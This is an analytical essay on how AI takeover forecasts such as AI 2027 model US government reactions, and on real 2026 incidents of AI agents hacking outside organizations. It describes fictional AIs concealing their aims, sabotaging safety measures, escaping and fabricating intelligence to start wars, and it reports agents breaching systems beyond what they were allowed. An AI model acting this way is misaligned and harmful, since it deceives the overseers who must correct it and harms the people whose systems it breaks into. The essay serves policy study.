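# How AI Scenario Forecasts Model the United States Government

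## Narrative forecasts and the parts of the US government they depict

A narrative forecast, or scenario, is a forecast written as a dated story. It describes one possible course of events in order, while other forecasts give a range of outcomes or a curve on a chart. Since 2024, several scenarios have described how the United States might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, and then superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In these stories, private companies build the systems. The federal government mostly watches at first and reacts later, and much of the plot depends on how it reacts.

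A forecast that narrates events month by month has to predict what the government will do, whereas a forecast of a single quantity, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, can leave the government out. If Chinese spies steal the leading model in February, for example, the March entry has to predict whether the President retaliates, and describing no response is also a prediction.

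The choice of which part of government to depict can also change the technical story. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional company, OpenBrain, keeps officials informed because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". By August 2027, the White House has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on production for national defense, to take the datacenters of weaker American labs and give them to OpenBrain. One official's decision would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, and computing power is the main bottleneck on research in the story.

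### Four texts

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was the first of these forecasts to draw wide attention. It is more an argument than a story, but it gives dates for its predictions. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", expected automated research to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned that he relied on a lot of speculation and projection, and noted that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

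The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published AI 2027 in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. In the scenario, a fictional AI company called OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, that take over more and more of its research, and China steals one of them. The story splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. AI 2027 describes what officials do, and when, in more detail than the other three texts.

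*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (Clymer, 2025) has a similar plot. A model named U3 automates its company's research and secretly acquires its own goals, and commercial and geopolitical competition outweighs people's worries about it. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) runs much longer, and its AI systems mostly do what people want. In one scene, Anthropic asks the State Department to pass safety findings on to Chinese labs, and the department refuses.

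### The federal actors

"The government" in these stories is a set of bodies with different powers. Their legal limits matter because a plot can easily give one body a power that belongs to another.

| Actor | What it can do alone | Where it depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| President and White House staff | Direct the executive departments, issue executive orders, command the armed forces, approve covert operations | Money and new statutory powers come from Congress |
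| National Security Council (NSC) | Bring departments together, prepare options, advise the President | Departments have to carry out whatever the President decides |
| Defense Department | Sign contracts with labs, attach security conditions, sponsor clearances | The President orders attacks; Congress supplies the money |
| Intelligence agencies | Collect foreign intelligence, detect spying, warn labs and officials | Covert action needs a presidential finding; wiretaps inside the country generally need a court order |
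| Commerce Department | Restrict chip exports, test AI models by agreement with companies | A licensing system for models would need a new law |
| Congress | Pass laws, fund or defund programs, subpoena witnesses | A bill needs the President's signature or two-thirds of both houses; the executive carries laws out |
| Federal courts | Halt an action that they find unlawful | Someone with standing has to sue first |

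The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing listed in the Commerce row. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and AI 2027, published two months before the change, uses the older name.

AI 2027 attributes most government actions to the President, his advisers and the Defense Department. Congress acts late, issuing subpoenas in October 2027 after a leak to the *New York Times*, and no court acts in the main narrative before the fork. The story often names only "the White House" as the actor. In August 2027, for example, the White House tightens chip export restrictions and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. In practice, export restrictions go through the Commerce Department, and the wiretaps would most likely need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret. Both steps could still happen, but each would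 involve more people who could delay, refuse or leak it. Cabinet officials in the story differ over nationalization, but it mostly treats the executive as one body.

### What a writer has to decide about them

Anyone who writes a narrative forecast has to choose when officials learn what AI systems the labs have, what prompts them to act, who decides, which power they use, how fast they use it, and whose advice they listen to. AI 2027 answers all six questions in its account of early 2027.

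In January a few dozen US officials know the full capabilities of Agent-2. In February OpenBrain presents the model to the NSC, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. They are most interested in its hacking ability, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalization. The President defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who argue against nationalization, and only tightens the security terms in OpenBrain's Defense Department contract. Then China steals the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The President responds by ordering cyberattacks on the Chinese lab, and military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team.

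Most of those steps could have gone another way without making the story much less believable. For example, the advisers could have been generals, or the briefing could have leaked to a Senate committee. These choices also constrain one another. A President who decides with a handful of people can act within days, so it matters a great deal who those people are. If the government needs a new statute, it acts more slowly and is harder for one company to steer.

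AI 2027 implies through its dates how fast the government can act, and readers can easily miss this assumption. Late in 2026, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Defense Department's contracts with OpenBrain. In May 2027, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models must get a security clearance within two months, and most employees get theirs in time. Urgency might well explain the change, since agencies move faster when a President is watching. But the faster pace is still an assumption about administrative capacity, and trends in AI research are not evidence for or against it.

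Readers of Laine's scenario pressed him on who would influence the government and whether it could withstand the AI companies. One commenter supposed that the leading labs would have supplanted the US government by the end of the story. Laine replied that politicians, whatever their flaws, are good at recognizing serious threats to their power, and that there is one government but several competing labs. The commenter answered that a system with so many veto points would react too slowly and would face companies with automated forces before it reached a decision. Both accept the premise of very capable AI but disagree about how the government would respond, which better data on AI progress would not settle.

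### How the AI 2027 team arrived at its government

The AI Futures Project supported the technical side of its story with supplements on compute, timelines, the speed of AI takeoff, AI goals and security. It published no supplement on how the government behaves. That part is based on the team's judgment, feedback from reviewers and tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play a crisis.

The AI Futures Project says it wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The number of exercises is somewhat uncertain, since the project's *About Us* page mentions "more than a dozen" behind the scenario, with hundreds of participants,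 and over 30 runs of the game in all.

A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It opens in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outdoes the best human programmers and China has stolen the weights. Each player represents an actor, such as a government or a lab. The format is a matrix game, which has very few rules. According to the AI Futures Project, a player states what the actor would do and what effect that would have. If others disagree, they discuss it briefly out of character and the facilitators rule on it.

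Such a game is a good way to find gaps in a plot. A lone writer can forget that the Chinese leadership can respond to an American cyberattack, which a player in that role will remember. The game can also turn up options nobody on the team had considered, and it makes people commit to a concrete action where an essay might stay vague. The team credits the exercises with these benefits.

The exercises are much weaker evidence about real officials, partly because of where they start. Each run begins in April 2027, after the theft and without any major government intervention, so no run can test whether the theft would happen or whether the government would hold off until then. The project chose that date because it believes, perhaps rightly, that major intervention is unlikely before someone automates research engineering.

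The players are another reason. Past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers, policymakers in Washington and journalists. Some of them know government well, but a staffer who plays the President for an afternoon does not face an election, objections from lawyers or a second crisis in the Middle East. People who spend four hours on a game about AGI also probably take AGI more seriously than the average cabinet secretary does. The rulings matter too, because if a player announces that the President seizes a datacenter, the seizure happens unless somebody at the table knows a legal reason why it should not.

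The project reports that most runs end in superintelligence, but sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company, sometimes someone invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a world war. The same opening leads to quite different governments, so AI 2027 selects its government from several that the project's players produced.

RAND, a research organization, built its exercises more narrowly. Players take the part of the NSC Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that prepares decisions for the President, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the meeting. They are given a crisis, discuss options from their staffs and recommend a course of action. RAND reported on four runs of one scenario, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of another. Girven, writing about the same program, counted 52 two-hour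 sessions across nine crisis scenarios, with policymakers among the players. The setup is closer to a real meeting than a free-form game is, and repeated runs show which recommendations recur. But the players only advise, so the exercises don't show what a President would do with the advice. Each session also starts with the crisis already before the committee, so the exercises can't show how long a real crisis would take to reach it.

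### A best guess, a probability and a recommendation

The AI 2027 team says its goal is predictive accuracy, but this doesn't imply that the team thinks the story will probably come true. If a scenario contains ten choices about the government, each 80% likely to be right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is about 11% (0.8^10). Before publication, the AI Futures Project conceded that any forecast this specific "will inevitably be inaccurate".

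Choosing the most likely event at each step does not always produce the most likely story. For example, a writer might give the government a 60% chance of staying passive until 2027 and a 40% chance of acting sooner. If passivity has five equally likely sequels, each of those complete stories has a probability of 12%. If early action has one sequel with a 75% chance of following, that story has a probability of 30%. A team that writes one period at a time can therefore miss the most likely story, though writing a full second draft after seeing the first ending gives it some chance to notice.

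Forecast dates also need careful reading. When *AI 2027* was published, its team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021), predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China, which few people were discussing then. According to *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), he expected them in mid-2024, about a year and a half after they were introduced in late 2022. One case proves little, but it shows that the government doesn't always act late.

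Other writers have made weaker claims for their scenarios, or hedged across several. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, written over three Sundays under the name romeo (2025), describes itself as a "mainline" scenario, though it notes that some details no longer have the author's full support. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios and does not offer them as predictions. They differ in whether AI-automated research brings rapid growth in capabilities and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI, and each has two endings. This design covers more possibilities than a single story, but readers cannot later check it against the calendar as they could a dated story.

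The AI Futures Project says the slowdown ending of AI 2027 is not a recommendation. The team thinks slowing down is a better decision than racing, but it does not endorse many of the choices in either branch. It wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to it. It then went back to the point where the endings diverge and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. In the resulting branch, according to the AI Futures Project's *Summary*, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers to help with safety. These steps are the team's guess at how the government would have to behave for things to go well, so they are weaker evidence of what the team expects the government to do.

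## Why scenarios start with a passive government

Both endings of AI 2027 share an opening in which federal officials learn what OpenBrain has built and mostly leave its research alone. They tighten security and retaliate against China after the theft of Agent-2, but until October 2027 nobody in government helps run the research or tries to slow it down. The government is "passive" only in this sense. The assumption matters because OpenBrain's models improve fastest while officials are still deciding what to do.

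### How AI 2027 delays the government

The delay begins with secrecy. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, only 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 officials know everything Agent-2 can do in January 2027. Fifteen officials work in the White House, five at the AI Safety Institute, and ten each at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The list includes no members of Congress or judges, while Chinese spies inside OpenBrain have known about its work for years. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts can't stop the company because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and "too out of the loop".

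In AI 2027, the AI company OpenBrain helps keep government passive. It cites Agent-2's dangers as a reason not to release the model, though it also wants to use the model for its own research. It had promised to show models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release, so the institute learns nothing about models that OpenBrain uses only internally.

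The February briefing gives the President access, but he still holds off on major action. AI is now his administration's second priority. According to the same footnotes, the first is always whatever crisis is happening at the time, such as a war in the Middle East or an arms buildup around Taiwan.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, news of the models is still spreading slowly through the government in May. The President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 and agree that AGI is probably imminent. Most other politicians and government employees underestimate the pace, partly because few of them have access to the models and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. The White House grasps the situation only in August. Until then, officials could dismiss a doubling or tripling of research speed as the equivalent of hiring good personal assistants.

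Three causes hold back different parts of the government. Congress does nothing before the October leak because it lacks access. Disbelief holds back the rest of the executive branch in May. The President has seen the model by then and expects AGI, but he has competing priorities, including one within AI policy, which is staying ahead of China. In July, weaker American labs ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support.

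Some of the apparent passivity is policy, and better information might not change it. Briefing fifty senators in March could get Congress involved earlier, but it could also persuade more people that America has to race.

AI 2027 treats disbelief as a mistake because AGI arrives on time in its story, but real officials can't be sure that it will. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of Aschenbrenner, cited a survey in which AI researchers expected the chance of automating work like their own to reach 50% only in 2060. He also argued that language models could not reason, citing the ARC puzzles, on which the best model then scored 43% against a human average of 84%. Later models have made that argument outdated, but his warning about false alarms has held up better. He wrote that leaders who expect a decisive contest within three years could justify almost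 anything to win it, including nationalizing labs and shutting out foreign researchers. An official who waits for stronger evidence may be avoiding drastic action over a false alarm.

### When other scenarios bring the government in

The four scenarios differ in how late the government gets involved and in what it then does.

| Scenario | When the government takes a significant part | What happens |
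|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | February 2027, then October 2027 | Tighter security terms and help with security; later, seats on a committee that governs OpenBrain |
| Situational Awareness | Alarm in Washington around 2026–27, a project by 2027–28 | Labs join a national effort, more or less voluntarily, and Congress pays for chips and power |
| Clymer | After U3 becomes superintelligent | Major powers fight a war that U3 has started with fabricated intelligence |
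| Laine | Around 2027 | The State Department refuses to pass Anthropic's safety findings to Chinese labs |

In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also predicts a slow start. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" and then abruptly take over the most important AI work. He cites two precedents. In early March 2020, most officials still played down Covid, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government responded more slowly to the prospect of an atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to the President in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

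Those precedents imply very different delays, a few weeks for the pandemic and about two years for the bomb. Everybody could see hospitals filling up in 2020, whereas the case for a bomb rested on the judgment of physicists. Early evidence of automated AI research would probably also depend on expert judgment, which suggests a delay closer to two years.

In Clymer's story, a faster bureaucracy would not help much by itself. U3 sabotages safety measures and secretly controls its creators' infrastructure, so officials would first have to discover that the information they receive is false. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, the State Department has accurate information in time but chooses not to share it.

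### What a two-month delay costs

AI 2027 provides numbers from which to work out the price of a late response. Its progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. If the multiplier stays constant, the calculation is:

ordinary-pace progress during the lag = progress multiplier × length of the lag

Suppose officials take two months to turn a briefing into a decision.

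| Start of the lag in AI 2027 | Multiplier | Algorithmic progress in two months, at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 4x | 8 months |
| June 2027 | 10x | 20 months |
| September 2027 | 50x | 100 months |

A memo that takes two months to reach the President in June therefore describes systems that are 20 months out of date at the normal pace of progress. That figure counts only progress in algorithms. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and the other half to added computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. When both are counted, the three delays equal about 5, 11 and 51 months of normal overall progress.

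The multiplier also rises while officials deliberate. The White House does not grasp what is happening until August, six months after the February briefing. If each published multiplier holds until the next one appears, OpenBrain makes 35 months of algorithmic progress in those six months (3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 10 + 10). August and September, at 25x and 50x, bring the total to 110 months before any official sits on OpenBrain's governing committee.

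The largest figures may be too high, because research has diminishing returns. If human researchers would exhaust the available improvements in five to ten years, research running 50 times faster would exhaust them in about 37 to 73 days. Most of the possible gains could then occur within a two-month lag, and progress would level off before it reached the equivalent of 100 months. The calculation also doesn't measure how much control the government has lost. After 20 months' worth of progress, officials might still be able to shut down a datacenter, though they would be dealing with a model that nobody had briefed them on.

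All of this depends on the multiplier, and the evidence from 2026 leaves its real value unclear. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reviewed that evidence in a report that year on automated AI research. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had set a new, faster trend in capabilities, but Epoch AI, a research group that independently tracks AI progress, saw no recent speedup as of August. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, its models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time.

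That last result implies much less than a fourfold speedup overall, because it covers one task and a lab also needs computing power and time to run experiments. AI 2027 also allows for this. In its scenario for March 2027, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

AI 2027 puts the research multiplier at 1.5x for early 2026, so a two-month lag would mean missing three months' worth of research at the normal pace. With no speedup, it would mean missing two. A 1.5x multiplier would raise the overall pace of AI progress by only about a quarter, which a benchmark trend might not show for some time, so Epoch AI's finding doesn't rule it out.

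An official deciding now faces a range of possible multipliers. In an invented example, there is a 90% chance that the multiplier stays at 1x and a 10% chance that it is already 10x. The expected progress during a two-month delay is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 months' worth at the 1x rate, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case. This is a reason to prepare early even if one doubts the scenario, but a weaker reason to take drastic steps, because those have downsides of their own if the acceleration never comes.

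### Are the modeled officials too slow?

Some readers find the governments in these scenarios implausibly passive. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a later scenario, asked why the government doesn't take over the AI companies when Congress is worried, the companies are too powerful and presidential candidates are competing to offer dramatic ideas. Laine also expects politicians to notice a threat to their power. Even Aschenbrenner, who predicts a late response, was impressed by how much attention Washington gave AI in 2023, when AI went from a fringe topic to the subject of major Senate hearings.

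Events since then give the critics some support. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, confronted Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of AI. In AI 2027, cabinet officials don't discuss nationalizing OpenBrain until early 2027. The chip export restrictions of 2022, which came earlier than expected, also support the critics.

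Other observers also see the government as passive. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wrote in June that neither the race between companies nor the race between the superpowers was meaningfully regulated. He wrote that the federal government had resisted the states' initiatives and "punted responsibility to Congress". Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared Situational Awareness with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true, had gained support or were on track. Most of the predicted political steps had not happened: the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and export controls had loosened. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or the end of the decade.

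If Dubach is right, the technology has so far followed Aschenbrenner's schedule more closely than the government has. This roughly fits scenarios that start with a passive government, but it is little evidence of how long the government will stay passive.

The critics' examples concern chips and the military use of models, where officials have something definite to act on, such as a shipment or the terms of a sale. Neither example shows the government stepping in because a lab is automating its own research, which is the kind of intervention AI 2027 leaves out until October 2027. The critics are right that a government indifferent to AI would be unrealistic, but they have not shown that the real one would interfere with research inside a lab in time.

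The government may also become active gradually rather than at a single moment. *Soft Nationalization* argues that a consolidated government project is unlikely in an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that federal control will grow in steps, through many policy levers. On that view, the government starts too late in AI 2027 and moves too suddenly in Aschenbrenner's scenario.

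### A threshold that outsiders cannot see

The opposite criticism is that even these slow officials notice too early. A lab's multiplier can rise from 3x to 10x without a product release or an accident. OpenBrain reaches 10x in June 2027 and doesn't release Agent-3-mini to the public until July. If it had kept that model private too, most of the government would have seen nothing new.

IFP warns that acceleration could come "quickly and with limited warning", and that the federal government lacks the institutions to keep up with the technical signs. Companies hold most of the useful information, such as how often humans review the AI's research, how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier labs to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but neither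 law requires disclosures specific to automated research. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would require a lab to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research.

The prospect of automated AI research is much less secret than in AI 2027. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a public letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly estimated that full automation of AI research will come by 2028. Officials have therefore been warned, but they have no independent way to check how close the labs are, and it is easy to delay acting on a general warning that arrives years ahead.

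The threshold may also matter less than it does in the scenarios. IFP notes that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate, for example because labs run short of data. In that case, officials would lose little by missing the threshold.

If the acceleration is real, though, the signs that voters and politicians notice most easily may come late. One reader of Laine's scenario expected the government to react once a company could credibly automate everyone's jobs. In AI 2027, the labs automate their own research first, and the strongest models affect the wider job market only after Agent-3-mini comes out in July. If the government waited for mass layoffs before acting, OpenBrain would already have replaced the systems that caused them.

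## Events that change the government's stance

Mass layoffs would alert officials late, but AI 2027 also includes several earlier "wake-up events", after which a government treats advanced AI as urgent. The kind of event a writer chooses affects who finds out about it and how much the lab can control what they hear.

### Four kinds of wake-up event

| Kind of event | Example in AI 2027 | Who finds out | What the government does |
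|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability | Agent-2's hacking, February 2027 | Officials whom OpenBrain briefs | Makes AI a higher priority and tightens a contract |
| Visible acceleration of research | The pace of progress by August 2027 | The White House and defense officials | Restricts chip exports further, tightens security and makes contingency plans |
| Leak to the press | A memo about Agent-4, October 2027 | Everyone | Congress issues subpoenas; officials join a committee that governs OpenBrain |
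| Accident or attack | None by an AI before the story splits | Nobody | A small group plans for a rogue AI in August 2027 |

The lab chooses what to show in a demonstration. OpenBrain's safety team has found that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. The hacking skill that worries the safety team makes the model more attractive to the Defense Department, which sees that skill as an advantage in cyberwarfare.

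Acceleration in AI research is harder to date because officials can explain away one fast month. In the story, the White House accepts that AIs are doing most of the research only after several fast months.

AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, attributes the government's reaction partly to a leaked memo, which reaches Congress, voters and foreign allies on the same day in October 2027. By then, the speed of AI progress has repeatedly surprised the White House for a year, and officials are already nervous.

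The victim of an AI accident or attack may be outside the lab, and can then report it without the lab's permission. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2, and US officials plan for a rogue AI but consider one unlikely. In the real world, AI agents had already broken into outside companies by July 2026, about a year before the fictional officials start planning.

### From event to action

An event changes policy only if someone detects it, works out its cause and briefs officials who can respond. Those officials must then decide what it means and choose an action. The October 2027 leak in AI 2027 shows how each step can fail.

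Detection is difficult because Agent-4 conceals its aims and runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. When tests find signs of sabotage, attribution remains uncertain because each anomaly has an innocent explanation and the company's leaders consider the evidence circumstantial. The briefing step fails completely. The safety team writes a memo in September, but the public learns about it only when a whistleblower gives it to the *New York Times*. The tech industry and the intelligence agencies then argue that America has to win an arms race, while many legislators want to stop AI. The White House can act quickly partly because it can expand its existing contract with OpenBrain.

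A government that misidentifies the cause of an event may act on the mistake instead of doing nothing. In Clymer's story, governments go to war over intelligence that an AI has fabricated. Officials who wrongly blamed a foreign state for an accident at an American lab could likewise retaliate against that state.

### Race, secure or slow down

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and hacks a company. Officials could treat this as a reason to race, because it shows how powerful the technology is and a rival may soon have it too. They could treat it as a reason to secure the labs with stronger containment and mandatory incident reporting. Or they could conclude that developers cannot control their systems and should slow down.

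Officials can agree on every fact about the incident and still choose different responses, because they may disagree about whether China would catch up during a pause or whether better safeguards would prevent the next escape. The incident provides little evidence on the first question and only some on the second.

A government can also combine these readings. On July 29, 2026, a reporter asked President Trump about OpenAI's hacking incidents. He replied, "we're looking at controls, we're also making sure that we lead", according to the BBC's *Trump considering AI controls after OpenAI hacking incidents*. He added that he didn't want restrictions that would put the United States second to China. In that answer, he favored securing the labs as long as the United States kept its lead.

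Officials can also influence how the government frames AI by choosing which events to emphasize. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of planting a recording device in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable reported in *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited the case as evidence of how far people would go to "supplant our leadership". He did not say a state was behind it, but he used a security failure at one company to argue for staying ahead.

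### The agent incidents of 2026

A series of real incidents in 2026 makes it possible to time these steps.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | First public reaction from the executive branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) | July 23: the White House is monitoring it |
| Anthropic models break into three organizations | Tests dating back to April | July 30 | Early August: the President says "we're looking at it" |
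| Meta and Google agents attempt breaches | No dates given | By late September | None reported separately |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | Summer | September 25 | Within days: agencies report no harm |
| Anthropic agents submit visa applications | May to August | October | Mid-October: officials tell Anthropic to help fix the problem |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had carried out the break-in from start to finish, according to TASS's *Reuters* dispatch of July 24. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible. OpenAI later traced the behavior behind the breach to May, as Otto (2026) reported in *OpenAI*.

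Michael Kratsios, the President's top technology adviser, was briefed within two days after OpenAI came forward, according to the Reuters article *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. The day Reuters published its report, two members of the House introduced a bill to let the federal government shut down dangerous AI models. They may have started writing it before the disclosure, since two days is little time to write a bill.

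The next steps were slower. Trump said "we're looking at it" when a reporter aboard Air Force One asked about both companies' incidents, indy100 reported in *Trump was asked about AI issues*. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the administration had still not explained how the voluntary model tests it announced in June would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*. Those tests were planned before the breach, so they were not a response to it.

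The cases involving government websites show that detection can come late. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed public data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried and failed to get into the Education Department's site. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, found the Education Department attempt. OpenAI agents had also probed an Australian government health site in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of this until August.

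The American agencies apparently heard about the probes from OpenAI, which said that it had notified them in recent weeks and that none of the incidents was a breach. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that the SEC said it knew of no unauthorized access to nonpublic information, and that the Education Department found no sign of an effect on its systems. These were reasonable damage checks, but they didn't require the agencies to consider whether labs should be allowed to run such agents. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems.

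### The FTC probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Axios reported that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

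The incidents have probably influenced the FTC's investigation since. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency subpoenaed both companies in mid-October for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, when the probe became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. An existing investigation can take up new incidents more quickly than a new program can, but consumer protection law is an indirect way to deal with agents that escape from tests.

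### The President rejects a slowdown

On September 12 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Trump rejected the idea. By September 14 he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Around the same time he told a tech summit by phone that fears of an AI takeover were "a hoax", but also said "we have to be careful", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

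In AI 2027, the company resists limits and Congress demands them after the leak. In September 2026, however, company leaders asked for a slower pace and the President refused. A lack of information doesn't explain his refusal, since the White House had known about the Hugging Face breach for seven weeks.

Trump was more willing to have officials work on securing the labs. He signed a voluntary accord with six companies on September 29, and on October 4 he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. He gave it 120 days to make recommendations. At its first official meeting, on October 15, members agreed to commission a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders also warned labs that week against reporting incidents late, and one of the leaders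 took charge of building a reporting system.

In the visa case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton cited the case as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The administration had not announced such a requirement by mid-November.

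In the Hugging Face case, a publicly known White House briefing came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The task force was created 75 days after the disclosure and had a four-month deadline. If officials in AI 2027 began a 120-day study in June 2027, OpenBrain would make about 95 months of ordinary algorithmic progress before they finished (10 + 10 + 25 + 50), ignoring diminishing returns. At the 1.5x multiplier that the scenario assigns to early 2026, it would make six months of progress. A four-month deadline could therefore be reasonable or far too slow depending on the multiplier, which officials can't currently check.

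### Single shocks and accumulation

The order of events in 2026 fits a gradual change in the government's stance, as incidents accumulated, better than a change caused by a single shock. Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, the White House was only monitoring the situation. By the time the President spoke of controls on July 29, OpenAI had taken responsibility for at least two hacking incidents, according to the BBC. The task force came after several more disclosures. The visa applications did little apparent damage, and the Director of National Intelligence would probably not have responded so publicly to them without the earlier incidents.

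Other explanations are possible. The task force might simply have taken 75 days to set up after the first breach. By then, senators from both parties were questioning OpenAI, and the labs' own leaders had called for a slowdown. Public opinion may have mattered too. In an October report on the FTC subpoenas, CBS News cited a recent poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Five incidents and one President aren't enough to separate these causes.

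Earlier in the year, however, a demonstrated capability led to a formal order before any of these incidents became public. Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws, which moved the White House toward vetting new models, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. On June 2, an executive order created a voluntary framework for new models. This resembles the February 2027 briefing in AI 2027, where officials also respond to hacking ability.

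An accumulation of events should make action more likely when the events are independent. Suppose each of the five steps from detection to action has an 80% chance of succeeding. One event then has about a one-in-three chance of leading to action (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). With five independent events, the chance that at least one leads to action is about 86%.

Real events are only partly independent of each other, because the same President decides what they all mean, even if different people detect each one. If he is determined not to slow down, better incident reports won't produce a slowdown unless they change his mind. Repeated incidents could even make him less worried, because officials who hear about a dozen escapes without serious harm may start to regard escapes as routine. The task force's work on reporting could improve detection and briefing, but the response would still depend on the President's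 judgment.

The 2026 cases are a poor guide to larger shocks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the Hugging Face breach in September as the most severe event the company had seen, but none of the disclosed incidents involved deaths or the loss of an essential service. The companies could usually investigate for weeks before they told the public. If an AI agent caused a regional blackout, the public would notice at once, and a President might have to respond within hours. That pressure might lead to controls that smaller incidents have not produced.

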